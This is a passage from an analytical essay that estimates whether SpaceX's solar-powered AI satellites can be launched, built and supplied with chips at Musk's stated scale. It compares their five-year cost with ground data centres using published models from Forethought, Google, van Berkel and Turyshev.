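This is already slightly over the limit, with nothing left for the frame, thrusters, propellant, pumps and lasers. SpaceX would have to save several hundred kilograms somewhere, possibly in the radiators. In the table, they shed about 230 watts per kilogram. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that light carbon-fiber panels could shed between 170 and 360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 for radiators of the Space Station's era. Panels at the top of that range would save about 230 kg, but nobody has flown them at this scale.

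Reaching 100 kW per ton would be much harder, because the satellite could then weigh only 1,500 kg. Even with the best radiators in Forethought's range, the array would have to produce over 310 watts per kilogram, nearly twice the best in Turyshev's range, and that would leave no mass for the frame or thrusters. The integrated panels that Gaalema and colleagues propose exceed 100 kW per ton only in theory. For the next several years, 70 kW per ton is the better figure for estimating launches, and it may prove optimistic.

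### Starship's record to December 2026

In The Singju Post's transcript, Musk says that SpaceX now launches about 2,500 tons a year. The company made 165 orbital launches in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*), for an average of about 15 tons per launch. If each had been a Starship carrying 100 tons, the total would have been 16,500 tons, enough for a gigawatt of AI1s. SpaceX can therefore reach its first target if Starship flies about as often as Falcon rockets do now.

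Starship is a long way from that. It has two stages, a Super Heavy booster and an upper stage called the ship, and SpaceX wants to catch both with mechanical arms on the launch tower and reuse them. The current model, version 3, first flew on May 22, 2026, on the program's twelfth test flight. One of the booster's 33 engines shut down early during the climb, and others failed to run properly on the way back, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026). Flight 13 carried 20 Starlink V3 satellites on July 24, according to ABC News' *SpaceX launches Starship on test flight, this time with most advanced Starlinks* (2026). Its booster came down on target, but Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026) described the splashdown as "hard."

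The autumn flights went better. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that Flight 14 reached orbit on September 28, a first for Starship, and released 26 Starlink V3 satellites. Flight 15 lifted off on November 13 and released another 26. The next day, the tower in Texas caught the returning ship on SpaceX's first attempt to catch one. Wall's *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (2026) reports that SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but it diverted to the Gulf of Mexico after a low-fuel alarm.

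These flights also give some evidence of how much Starship can carry. A Starlink V3 weighs about two tons by van Berkel's figures, so Flights 14 and 15 each carried about 52 tons. Musk told analysts on October 20 that Flight 14 was only about half loaded, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). A full load would then be about 104 tons. Van Berkel assumes 200 tons per flight, or 50 flights to launch 10,000 tons, which would take a larger Starship than the one SpaceX is flying. Musk plans a version 4 with about three times the thrust of the Saturn V Moon rocket, up from a little over twice for version 3.

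Reuse is the least proven part of Starship. SpaceX caught three version 1 boosters on earlier flights and flew two of them again, according to company notes reproduced in *Starship Flight 15* (David, 2026). It has not yet caught a version 3 booster or flown any ship twice. In June, Musk hoped for full reusability by the end of 2026, but SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said on the October call that the company aims to refly a ship early in 2027. Flight 16 is probably the last chance to catch both stages this year. Its earliest launch date is December 16, according to *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* (Lausson, 2026).

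SpaceX is at least flying more often. The gaps between flights since May were 63, 66 and 46 days, and the gap before Flight 16 would be 33 days.

### From one flight a month to sixteen an hour

On the October call, Musk forecast weekly Starship flights at some point in the first half of 2027 and two a week in the second half, possibly more by the end of the year. Two flights a week would carry 10,400 tons a year. At 70 kW per ton, that is 0.73 GW of AI1s a year if the flights carried nothing else. To reach his target of 1 GW a year by the end of 2027, Starship would have to fly more than twice a week in the last months.

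SpaceX will also need those flights for other payloads. Wall reports that the company wants 100,000 Starlink V3 satellites, which would fill about 2,000 Starships. Permits also limit flights. The research firm Sacra notes that in May 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration raised its limit at SpaceX's Texas launch site from 5 Starship launches a year to 25. Weekly flights would require a higher limit or a second site, and SpaceX has begun moving a booster to Florida.

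The jump after 2027 is much larger. Musk said in June that SpaceX could probably launch a million tons a year in about three years, 400 times as much as now. Even with Starship carrying nearly seven times as much as an average SpaceX launch in 2025, the company would need 60 times as many launches. SpaceX took four years to increase its launches about fivefold from 31 in 2021, which was extraordinary by industry standards. Musk's plan requires roughly twelve times as much growth in less time.

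Musk told Patel and Collison that 20 to 30 Starships could make 10,000 launches a year. With 30 ships, each would have to fly every 26 hours. On Flight 15, the ship took 22.5 hours to return, which would leave less than four hours to inspect it, stack it on a booster, load satellites and refuel. Part of the delay comes from Earth turning under the orbit, so that a ship has to wait until its path passes over the launch site again. SpaceX can shorten some flights, and Musk said it would build more than 30 ships, enough for 20,000 or 30,000 launches a year. At 70 kW per ton, 30,000 launches would put up 210 GW, and a terawatt would take 143,000 launches.

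Musk said in June that Starship would fly "more than once per hour down the road". One flight an hour would add about 61 GW a year. A terawatt a year would take about sixteen flights an hour, or about 390 a day. Musk has pointed out that airlines make more than 100,000 flights a day, but they spread those flights over thousands of airports, and Starship has to stay clear of populated areas because it could explode.

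The dawn-dusk orbit tightens the launch schedule, because Earth's rotation carries a launch site under the orbit's plane only twice a day, near dawn and near dusk. A rocket that leaves at noon ends up in an orbit with much more shadow. SpaceX plans a launch site in Louisiana that Musk says may have about 20 towers, or more. If each of 20 towers launched once at dawn and once at dusk every day, the site would make 14,600 flights a year, enough for 102 GW. A terawatt would need about ten such sites. SpaceX could lengthen the launch windows by accepting longer eclipses, or send some satellites to the orbits tilted 30 degrees, where they need heavy batteries. SpaceX could also lose half its windows, because a northbound launch from Louisiana crosses the middle of the United States.

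A near-polar orbit also reduces the payload, because Earth's eastward spin doesn't add to the rocket's speed. The rocket has to supply roughly 350 meters per second more than it would for a typical Starlink orbit. If the ship weighs 170 tons without its cargo, including the fuel it needs to land, this reduces the payload by about 25 tons. Launching a terawatt a year would then take 22 flights an hour instead of 16.

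Musk's view that fuel becomes hard to supply only at around a terawatt a year looks about right. A version 3 Starship burns roughly 1,100 tons of methane per flight, so launching a terawatt a year would use nearly 160 million tons, or between 5 and 6 percent of the world's annual natural gas output. That is still little fuel for the power it would put in orbit. The methane from one flight, burned in an efficient power plant, would run that flight's 7 MW of satellites for about seven weeks, while the satellites are supposed to last five years.

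### Building a satellite every five seconds

Gigasat, the Bastrop factory where SpaceX plans to build AI1, is to cover 11 million square feet on a 1,000-acre site. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* (2026) describes it as more than ten times the size of Starfactory, the company's largest spacecraft plant so far. Gigasat would make nearly everything except the processors, from silicon ingots and wafers for the solar cells to complete satellites. In June the solar plant was under construction, but SpaceX had not broken ground on the satellite building. Musk expected both to be running "at some reasonable volume" by the end of 2027.

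Tom's Hardware considers a 2027 start credible because the arrays, wiring and satellite bodies are mostly conventional work that SpaceX already does for Starlink. Starlink's current rate supports this for the first gigawatt. SpaceX flew its fiftieth Starlink mission of 2026 on May 30, which works out to about nine satellites a day at 24 to 29 per mission. Adding a gigawatt a year would require 18 AI1 satellites a day. Each AI1 is more than twice as heavy as the Starlinks now flying, but SpaceX has increased production by larger factors before.

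At 100 GW a year, the factory would have to finish a satellite every 47 seconds, and at a terawatt, every five seconds. Carmakers already work at a similar scale, with Toyota building around ten million vehicles a year, many of them nearly as heavy as an AI1. No one has built spacecraft at that rate, but assembling them looks like a smaller obstacle than launching them.

#### Solar cells

A terawatt of AI1s would need about 0.9 TW of solar cells, as manufacturers rate them. The world's solar factories, most of them in China, can already make more than 1 TW a year. SpaceX and Tesla hope to make 100 GW of cells a year. If the cells survive in space and the two companies don't use them on the ground, that would supply about 110 GW in orbit, which is roughly what Musk hopes for at the end of 2029.

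Radiators are no harder to supply. At 5 kg of aluminum per square meter, a terawatt's worth would take 3.7 million tons a year, about 5 percent of world production.

#### Replacement

If each satellite lasts five years, a fleet that adds a terawatt a year would stop growing at 5 TW, or about 33 million satellites. After that, the 6.7 million satellites launched each year would only replace worn-out ones. Even the million-satellite constellation in SpaceX's application would need 200,000 replacements a year, or about 12 Starship flights a day for as long as it operated. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) puts that constellation at tens of millions of GPUs. At 72 per satellite, it would have 72 million.

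Companies on the ground also replace their chips every several years, but they keep the building, the cooling and the power supply. In orbit, the chips, cooling and power supply all burn up together. Orbit needs far fewer solar cells while the fleet is growing, but having to replace them so often removes most of that advantage once growth stops. Keeping 5 TW running in orbit takes about 0.9 TW of new cells a year. Solar farms on the ground need 6.6 TW of panels for each continuous terawatt, or 33 TW for the same output. Those panels last about 30 years, so replacing them takes 1.1 TW a year, or 1.5 TW if cooling adds 40 percent to the load.

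### A billion chips

Musk equates a terawatt with a billion processor chips of the largest possible size, each using a kilowatt. A lithography machine prints a chip's circuits by shining light through a patterned plate called a reticle. It can expose only about 26 by 33 mm at a time, and a chip that fills this area is called "full reticle". Nvidia's Rubin GPU joins two such chips and draws 1,800 watts, or 900 watts per chip, so a kilowatt each is a reasonable round figure once the satellite's other electronics are included.

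About 60 chips this size fit on a standard silicon wafer. A billion chips a year would take almost 17 million wafers, or 1.4 million a month, and more in practice because some chips are always defective. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, could produce about 17 million wafers in 2024 across all its plants, but most of those were for older, simpler chips. A terawatt a year would need at least 17 million wafers made with the most advanced process.

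The machines that print the chips are scarce as well. An advanced wafer goes through extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography about 20 times, and one EUV machine can handle about a million exposures a year. Making the processors alone would take at least 330 machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier, and it sold 44 in 2024.

#### Memory

In June, Musk mentioned memory in only one sentence, saying the chips will need "a lot of memory to go with that". Memory may be a bigger problem than the processors. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers build by stacking memory chips. With eight stacks of 12, each GPU uses 96 memory chips. A terawatt would take half a billion GPUs and 48 billion memory chips.

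At about 500 memory chips per wafer, that comes to 8 million wafers a month. Manufacturers worldwide process only about 2 million wafers a month of this type of memory, called DRAM, including the memory for every phone and laptop, so Musk's terawatt would need four times current production. Even 100 GW a year would take two-fifths of it. These estimates assume no defects and leave out the memory attached to the satellites' ordinary processors, so the real requirement would be higher.

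Future chips may need less silicon per kilowatt. A processor that ran hotter and drew 2 kW would halve the number of chips required, but it would do less computing per watt, which would offset much of the gain.

#### The Terafab

Musk guesses that the existing chip industry will reach about 100 GW a year, but he gives no date. That figure is high for the near future. Van Berkel cites a projection that well under 100 GW of data center capacity, for training and inference, will be added worldwide in 2030. For the other 900 GW, Musk proposes the Terafab, a chip factory in Austin, Texas, that SpaceX would run with Tesla. It would cover about 100 million square feet, ten times the area of Tesla's Texas car factory. He says it could reach a terawatt a year with existing chipmaking technology, though "with a lot of difficulty".

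Tom's Hardware gives the Terafab's goal as 100 to 200 million advanced chips a year for the same terawatt. This is consistent with Musk's figure of a billion only if Tom's Hardware is counting finished products that each combine five to ten full-size chips and draw 5 to 10 kW. The factory needs the same amount of silicon under either count.

Critics object mainly to the lack of experience. As Tom's Hardware points out, none of Musk's companies has ever manufactured a chip, and they propose to start with 2-nanometer technology, the most advanced generation in production. Tesla has designed chips for years, but manufacturing them is a different skill. A chipmaker must perform over a thousand steps on each wafer with almost no errors, and established companies spend years learning to do that for each new process. Intel has made chips for more than half a century and still fell years behind schedule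 when it tried to move to smaller circuits.

The other objection is scale. TSMC took about three and a half years to bring its first Arizona plant from groundbreaking to volume production, and the plant's announced capacity was 20,000 wafers a month. The Terafab would need the capacity of about 70 such plants for its processors alone. By Musk's estimate of the industry's output, it would also have to supply most of the chips for the few hundred gigawatts a year that he expects in orbit by early 2031, so it would need the capacity of dozens of Arizona plants by then.

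SpaceX was more cautious with investors. In the S-1 prospectus it filed in May 2026, before listing its shares, it warned that it could not secure enough chips at the time, according to Tom's Hardware. It has since committed to using Nvidia chips in its satellites, so for now they will depend on the same supply as nearly every other AI company.

### Whether power or chips run out first

A data center needs chips wherever it is. Launching a rack does not create any computing if that rack could have run on the ground, so orbit adds to the world's total only when companies have more chips than they can power on Earth. With all quantities in gigawatts a year:

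computing added = the smaller of C and (G + O)

C is the supply of chips, G is how much new computing the ground can power and house, and O is how much SpaceX can launch. Suppose the industry makes 100 GW of chips and the ground can take 40. Orbit can then add up to 60 GW. If the ground can take 100 or more, orbit adds nothing, however many rockets SpaceX has. (It might still be cheaper, which is a separate argument.)

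When chips are scarce, orbit is a worse place for them than the ground, because nobody can make repairs there. If a satellite fails or falls out of orbit, its owner loses all 72 chips on board. An owner on the ground can also keep old chips running for longer than five years.

Musk believes power will run short before chips do, because chip production is growing faster than electricity supply. In October he told analysts that power, cooling and infrastructure limit AI deployment more than chips do. He knows the problem firsthand, since he said he often spends four days a week in Memphis getting Colossus 2 running. The long waits for turbines and grid connections also support his view.

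The IEA's forecast cannot show whether chips or power will be scarcer, because it already allows for shortages of both. It may seem to favor Musk, since at its forecast growth of about 11 GW a year, there would be nowhere to plug in most of the AI chips if the industry made 100 GW of them a year by 2030. Google's agreement to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing, which Tom's Hardware mentions, is also ambiguous. Google designs its own chips, and might be renting capacity because it has run out of powered sites or because it can't get enough chips made.

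SpaceX's own plans for 2027 weaken Musk's case. On the same October call, he said he was fairly confident of adding 10 GW of computing on the ground that year, and that SpaceX would install 20 GW of power, cooling and related equipment so that these would not hold it back. If both plans succeed, SpaceX will end the year with much more power than its chips can use (G is 20 and C is 10 in the equation above). Any rack it launched into orbit in 2027 could have run in Texas or Tennessee instead.

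Musk could fairly answer that this is only one unusually fast builder, and that the same approach won't work for an industry adding 100 GW a year. Twenty companies can't all buy the same gas engines, and SpaceX hasn't yet installed the 20 GW. It is also reasonable to launch some satellites before they are needed, to learn how. But his example shows that a company with enough money can still get ahead of the power shortage, and the companies buying most of the chips have a great deal of money.

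Forethought thinks that Starship launches could be cheap and frequent enough for orbital computing to matter within three to five years, but that chip production may be the limiting factor by then. Construction times also suggest that chips will be the limiting factor for most of this decade. A gas-powered campus takes under two years to build and an advanced chip plant takes more than three, so power companies and data center builders usually have time to prepare for an increase in chip supply. The Terafab is the only project that proposes an increase too large for anyone to prepare for. If it worked, it would help create the power shortage that Musk's satellites are meant to relieve. Without it, data centers on the ground and in orbit would have to share about 100 GW of chips a year, making a terawatt a year in orbit impossible even with all the rockets Musk wants.

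## Whether orbit will be the cheapest place to compute

Musk's fifth premise, which does not depend on a power shortage, is that orbit will be the cheapest place to compute within a few years. Based on the published cost estimates, this is plausible for the 2030s but not for the date he gave, and the saving would probably be modest. Chips cost the same in both places and make up about two-thirds of the total cost, and even in the most favorable estimate, computing in orbit is less than a fifth cheaper than on the ground.

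### Musk's dates

At a US-Saudi investment forum on November 19, 2025, Musk guessed that solar-powered satellites would be the cheapest way to run AI "perhaps in the four or five year time frame", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk plans Saudi data center as part of Trump strategy*. Two months later, at Davos, he shortened his estimate to two years, "maybe three at the latest", as Fortune reported. The merger memo of February 2, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes, gave two to three years. In the interview with Patel and Collison three days later, he said 36 months or less, "but probably closer to 30 months", according to Fortune.

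The forecasts from January and February put the date between January 2028 and February 2029. Van Berkel dates the memo's forecast and its figure of 100 kW per ton to October 2025, but SpaceX published both in February. The correct date matters because it shows that Musk brought the forecast forward by more than a year in the months before SpaceX sold its shares.

He has not updated the forecast since. In June he didn't claim that orbit would be cheaper, and Dolphin Research's *SpaceX (Trans)* (2026), an account of the August 4 earnings call, records no new date. He told analysts in August that the computer for the Starmind satellites would be much simpler than Nvidia's normal rack and "will cost less", so SpaceX would use it on the ground as well. According to Statementdog's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), he reasoned that a computer good enough for space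 is one SpaceX also wants on Earth. That is sensible, but it doesn't narrow the cost gap between orbit and the ground, because a cheaper computer lowers costs in both places by the same amount.

SpaceX was more cautious in its prospectus, warning that the timeline for launching 100 GW of computing a year "involves unproven or new innovations, and may be difficult or impossible to determine" (quoted by Van Berkel). If SpaceX cannot predict when it will reach that scale, it cannot predict when costs that depend on scale will fall. The FCC did not assess commercial viability when it licensed the constellation in November, saying this was not its role, according to *Starmind: licensed, not proven* (Canales, 2026).

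### Why free electricity saves so little

A gigawatt of computing running continuously uses 8.76 TWh a year. At $70 per megawatt-hour (MWh), a plausible price for a large American customer, the electricity costs about $610 million. Van Berkel estimates $0.6 billion a year for electricity and $35 billion to $60 billion for building the data center. Energy is therefore 5 to 8 percent of the owner's total spending over five years.

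Forethought reaches a similar result using a different method. It estimates that a gigawatt of grid-powered computing costs $37.6 billion over five years, including $25.6 billion for computing hardware. Electricity at $70 per MWh would be 8 percent of the total.

Some articles on orbital computing give electricity a much larger share of costs. *When to compute in space* (2025) repeats a claim that electricity takes 40 to 60 percent of a data center's annual expenses, or $5 million to $10 million a year for a very large site. The percentage can be right, because "annual expenses" leaves out the chips and the building. In van Berkel's breakdown, energy is about two-thirds of the running costs, but those are only about $0.9 billion a year. The dollar figure fits a much smaller site. At $70 per MWh, $10 million would power a 16 MW site for a year, and that is less than a fiftieth of the size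 of Colossus 2.

Free sunlight therefore can't cut the cost of AI computing by more than about 8 percent, even if the solar array cost nothing to build and launch. Idle chips waste more money than free sunlight could save. The electricity for a rack costs about 12 percent as much as the rack itself, so a satellite whose chips did 12 percent less work than the same chips on the ground would lose all it saved on electricity.

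If the Terafab or another supplier cut the price of computing hardware to a quarter of today's without changing its power draw, electricity would rise to about 17 percent of the cost of computing on the ground. Musk's argument from sunlight would be stronger then than it is now, when buyers pay Nvidia more than $25,000 per kilowatt of hardware.

The larger possible saving is on equipment. A ground site needs transformers, backup generators, chillers and a building, and AI1 replaces these with a solar array and radiators. Whether that saves money depends on what the satellite costs to build and launch.

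### One AI1 against one rack on the ground

An AI1 averages 120 kW. A rack on the ground drawing that much would use 5,256 MWh over five years, which costs about $370,000 at $70 per MWh. An AI1 weighs 2.14 tons at SpaceX's specific power, so avoiding that bill would cover a launch price of about $170 per kilogram. Including the electricity for cooling, which Forethought puts at 7 to 10 percent of the total at Google's and Meta's sites, raises that price to about $190.

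If a satellite cost no more than a building, that would be the break-even launch price, at which orbit and the ground cost the same. A full comparison must include the other costs too. The next table uses Forethought's ground costs, scaled down to 120 kW. For the satellite, it assumes that SpaceX can build everything except the computer for $500 per kilogram and launch the satellite for $100 per kilogram, both well below today's prices.

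| Cost over five years | Ground | AI1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | $3,072,000 | $3,072,000 |
| Electricity | $368,000 | none |
| Building, power and cooling equipment, staff, taxes | $1,072,000 | none |
| Satellite without its computer, 1,640 kg | none | $820,000 |
| Launch, 2,140 kg | none | $214,000 |
| Extra satellite hardware and launches to make up for dead chips | none | $393,000 |
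| Total | $4,512,000 | $4,499,000 |

With those two prices, the costs are almost exactly equal. The ground figures look sound, because van Berkel's numbers give a similar result. Everything in his list except computing hardware adds up to between $27 billion and $43 billion per gigawatt. Spread over 20 years, with his running costs added, that is $11 billion to $15 billion for each five-year period, compared with Forethought's figure of $12 billion.

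The 20 years matter because a ground site outlasts three or four generations of chips, while SpaceX has to replace the whole satellite with each generation. If the satellites lasted four years instead of five, each year of computing in orbit would cost 25 percent more.

The cost of chip failures is the least certain item. When a GPU fails in orbit, the solar panels and radiators that served it also go unused. Forethought assumes that satellites lose 9 percent of their computing a year and adds 38 percent to the cost of launch and non-chip hardware to compensate. It adds nothing for the chips, reasoning that a ground operator would have to buy the same replacements. That understates the relative cost of orbit if the manufacturer replaces a ground operator's failed chips under warranty. At the middle failure rate from Meta's data, a satellite delivers 86 percent of the computing it started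 with. If SpaceX had to bear that whole loss, computing in orbit would cost 6 percent more than on the ground in this example, instead of the same.

The table also assumes that the satellite is used as much as the rack. Pausing the chips during eclipses would reduce computing by 4 percent, a loss of about $190,000, or half the electricity saving. If customers used the satellites 10 percent less than ground racks for any other reason, for example because their work needs many racks together, the loss would be about $500,000. Satellites can serve users on the day and night sides of the world in turn, which might keep them busier than ground sites, but a data center in Texas can also serve users in Asia.

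#### The price of the satellite

Most arguments about orbital computing concentrate on launch prices. In this calculation, the price of building the satellite matters as much.

| Cost to build the satellite without its computer | Break-even launch price |
|---|---|
| $200 per kg | $330 per kg |
| $400 per kg | $180 per kg |
| $500 per kg | $105 per kg |
| $600 per kg | $30 per kg |
| Above about $640 per kg | none, even if launches are free |

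Outside estimates put the cost of building a Starlink at around $1,000 per kilogram. At that cost, AI1 would be more expensive than computing on the ground even if launch were free. But AI1 could cost less per kilogram, because it is mostly solar panels and aluminum, which factories can make cheaply in volume, while a Starlink is full of radio equipment. A new car, for comparison, costs around $20 to $30 per kilogram. SpaceX therefore has good reason to build its own solar cell plant in Bastrop, but it would need to roughly halve its cost per kilogram with a new design, and it has not said what an AI1 will cost.

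Orbit looks more competitive under two other assumptions. The break-even launch price rises from $105 to about $225 per kilogram if AI1 can run at its 150 kW peak all the time, which the design's thin margins for power and cooling make unlikely. It rises to about $300 if orbit is compared with the most expensive of Forethought's ground sites, which has enough batteries to run without a grid connection. XTB, a brokerage, reported in August that Nvidia's newer chips would raise a satellite's capacity to about 250 kW, but the break-even price would stay the same if the satellite's weight rose in proportion.

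### What the published models assume

Forethought's model is the most complete, because it prices the whole system on both sides. It gives three cases for each.

| Case | Cost per GW over five years | Excluding computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Ground, off the grid with full battery storage | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
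| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

Forethought assumes that as the launch price falls, the computer and other hardware also get lighter, losing 17 percent of their mass in the $100 case and 54 percent in the $50 case. A satellite that was still heavy when launches reached $50 per kilogram would save less. Orbit costs 18 percent less than the cheapest ground site on the most favorable assumptions and 31 percent more on the least favorable.

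Forethought also gives two thresholds for the cost of power alone, which people sometimes confuse with this one. It finds that solar power in orbit becomes cheaper than off-grid solar power on the ground at about $250 per kilogram, and cheaper than any current source on the ground at about $50. A company could have cheaper power in orbit and still pay more for computing there.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google also calculate that if launch prices fall to $200 per kilogram, the yearly cost of launching a kilowatt of satellite would roughly equal the yearly cost of a kilowatt of power for a data center on the ground. They expect this by the mid-2030s if the industry launches enough. In their alternative case, with 72 percent less mass launched, the price is $300 per kilogram, or about $1,200 per kilowatt each year. These figures imply that the price falls by about a fifth each time the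 total mass launched doubles, and that reaching $200 takes about 370,000 tons. SpaceX would need almost 150 years to launch that much at its present 2,500 tons a year, so the forecast depends on Starship flying often.

At Google's threshold of $200 per kilogram, launching AI1 costs about $710 per kilowatt each year, compared with $613 for electricity at $70 per MWh. The threshold is close to the $170 per kilogram given by the simple calculation. Google's threshold is higher than Forethought's $100 because it leaves out the cost of building the satellite.

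Van Berkel also leaves that cost out and uses Musk's figure of 10 kg per kilowatt. A one-gigawatt system would then weigh 10,000 tons and cost $2 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram, which he calls modest next to the price of a data center. He thinks solar power and simple radiators could make orbit competitive for inference. But if a satellite lasts five years, spending $2 billion on launch saves only about $3 billion in energy, a net saving of $1 billion on a project costing at least $35 billion.

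Turyshev is much less optimistic. He estimates that a realistic satellite weighs 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt and uses 40 as a representative value. To match ground infrastructure costing $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, he calculates, an operator could spend $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on building and launching the satellite, before counting communications, operations, idle time or a short life. Falcon 9's public price for the launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that budget.

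Van Berkel and Turyshev differ mostly because they assume different masses per kilowatt. At Turyshev's 40 kg per kilowatt, van Berkel's gigawatt would cost $8 billion to launch instead of $2 billion, more than twice the cost of the energy it replaces. At AI1's 14 kg per kilowatt, Turyshev's allowance would rise to between $700 and $2,800 per kilogram. The top of his range is too high, though, because it compares the full price of long-lived ground equipment with that of a satellite that burns up after a few years. Forethought's five-year figure of $12,000 per kilowatt is a fairer benchmark. It leaves $300 per kilogram for Turyshev's satellite and about $670 for AI1 at its average load, to cover both construction and launch.

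SpaceX's figure of 70 kW per ton therefore matters as much to the economics as anything about Starship. Doubling the satellites' planned mass would halve the break-even launch price, even if the extra mass cost nothing to build.

Canales found that four independent cost models put orbital computing at about one and a half to more than three times the cost of computing on the ground. (He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's application.) The models' range fits present conditions. If launch costs $1,500 per kilogram and satellites cost $1,000 per kilogram, the AI1 in the example would cost $9.8 million over five years, a little over twice as much as the rack on the ground.

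### What a launch costs

Turyshev's comparison implies a public Falcon 9 price of about $3,400 per kilogram for a customer who buys the whole rocket. Forethought assumes that reaching orbit currently costs about $1,500 per kilogram. SpaceX spends less to launch its own satellites than a customer would pay, which gives it an advantage over anyone who has to buy a launch. That advantage is smaller when SpaceX could have sold the flight to a customer, because it gives up the revenue.

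Starship's cost depends mainly on how many times each vehicle flies. Forethought assumes that a Starship costs $90 million to build and a few million dollars per flight to operate. It estimates a cost of $228 per kilogram if SpaceX reuses the booster but throws away the ship. Reusing both would cost much less. But Forethought assumes 150 tons of cargo, and recent flights suggest that the current version can carry about 104. Flying to the dawn-dusk orbit reduces that by about 25 tons.

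| Flights per vehicle | Cost per flight | Per kg, 150 tons | Per kg, 104 tons | Per kg, 79 tons to dawn-dusk orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $14 million | $93 | $135 | $177 |
| 25 | $7.6 million | $51 | $73 | $96 |
| 50 | $4.8 million | $32 | $46 | $61 |
| 100 | $2.9 million | $19 | $28 | $37 |

To launch AI1s for $100 per kilogram with the current rocket, SpaceX would need to fly each booster and ship about 25 times. With a larger Starship, ten flights of each would be enough.

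SpaceX first reflew a Falcon 9 booster in March 2017. A booster made its tenth flight in May 2021, and another its 25th in January 2025. Starship's upper stage is harder to reuse because, unlike Falcon's booster, it returns from orbit. SpaceX hopes to refly one for the first time early in 2027. At Falcon's pace, an upper stage would make its tenth flight in 2031 and its 25th around the end of 2034. SpaceX has more experience now and wants to fly much more often, so it could well be faster. To meet Musk's forecast, it would have to do in one or two years what took four to eight with Falcon.

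The company's own targets are hard to interpret. On the August call, Johnsen said that Starship is meant to carry four times as much as Falcon 9 and to cut launch costs tenfold. If he meant the cost per kilogram, a tenth of Falcon's public price is $340, which is too expensive for AI1 in nearly every case above. If he meant the cost of a whole flight, the cost per kilogram would fall 40-fold, to about $85. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reported a projected 99 percent decline in the cost to orbit, which would reduce the same starting price to $34 per kilogram.

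Forethought estimates that propellant and ground operations set a minimum launch cost of about $13 per kilogram, so cheap launches are physically possible. Musk's forecast still fails, or at least looks several years early, because SpaceX has to make Starship reusable, fly it many times, and learn to build satellites for half of what they cost now. Forethought thinks orbit could match the ground on cost within three to five years of May 2026, if Starship's development stays on track. That range runs from 2029 to 2031 and starts only a few months after the latest date Musk gives.

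### Who disputes the date

Many of the people who reject Musk's timetable accept that computing may eventually move to space. Jeff Bezos, who owns the rocket company Blue Origin, predicted in October 2025 that orbital data centers would become cheaper than ground ones within the next couple of decades. Like Musk, he cited the constant sunlight, with no clouds or weather. He expects the change to take much longer than Musk does, although Blue Origin is among the companies planning orbital data centers.

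Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was harsher. In February 2026 he called the idea ridiculous under present conditions and said that orbital data centers would not matter at scale this decade. He cited the cost of launching compared with the cost of power on Earth, and the difficulty of fixing a broken GPU in space. His first reason is correct at today's prices, since launching an AI1 for $1,500 per kilogram would cost almost nine times as much as the electricity it saved, but it weakens quickly as launches get cheaper. The difficulty of repairs adds about $390,000 per satellite in the example above, which is not decisive. OpenAI has committed to very large ground campuses, so Altman, like Musk, has an interest in the answer.

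An executive at Microsoft, which also builds on the ground, said a move from land to low orbit would be a surprise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Deutsche Bank expects orbit to come close to parity only well into the 2030s, according to the CNN article *Elon Musk’s bold new plan to put AI in orbit* (2026). This is near Google's date for $200 launches, and Google has more reason than a bank to be optimistic because it is building its own satellites.

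Starcloud, the startup that flew the H100, agrees with Musk. Van Berkel summarizes its white paper's case as cheap solar energy, lower cooling costs from radiators, and almost unlimited room to grow. Starcloud's figures for launch have ranged from $30 per kilogram to the $500 that its chief executive cited in March 2026, as Canales notes. Launching an AI1 would cost $64,000 at the low price and $1.07 million at the high one. If launch and the satellite each cost $500 per kilogram, computing in orbit would cost about 26 percent more than on the ground. Forethought calls Starcloud's published costs overly optimistic, but allows that the company may have engineering ideas that a general model leaves out.

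For orbit to be the cheapest place to compute, SpaceX's satellites must also beat the company's own data centers on the ground, so they have to be cheaper as SpaceX gets better at building those. In its prospectus, the company claims an advantage in both cost and speed for the AI sites it has already built. Sataua (2026) points out in *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* that Musk talked mostly about ground data centers on the August call.

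### Whether speed is worth the extra cost

The best reply to all these models is that they compare costs when speed may matter more. When computing is scarce, a company that can start a rack six months sooner may earn more from those months than it would ever save on power. Forethought also argues that if permits and building times on Earth stay as they are, space may become the fastest place to build whether or not it is cheaper. A satellite operator deals with a few federal agencies, while a ground developer needs approval for each site.

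SpaceX's results suggest that starting to compute a month earlier is worth about as much as five years of free electricity. Constellation Research's *SpaceX's Q2 takeaways* reports that Johnsen told analysts new spending on computing was paying for itself in less than a year. Dolphin Research records Musk's guess that computing brings in $30 to $50 per watt. He didn't say over what period, but a year would fit Johnsen's claim, given van Berkel's construction cost of $35 to $60 per watt. At that rate, 120 kW earns between $300,000 and $500,000 a month.

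If SpaceX reused Starship's booster but not the ship, and built its satellites for $1,000 per kilogram, an AI1 would cost about $6 million over five years, a third more than the ground rack. Three to five months of revenue would cover the difference. Orbit could therefore be a good investment years before it is the cheapest place to compute, provided that building on the ground really does take that much longer and customers keep paying today's prices.

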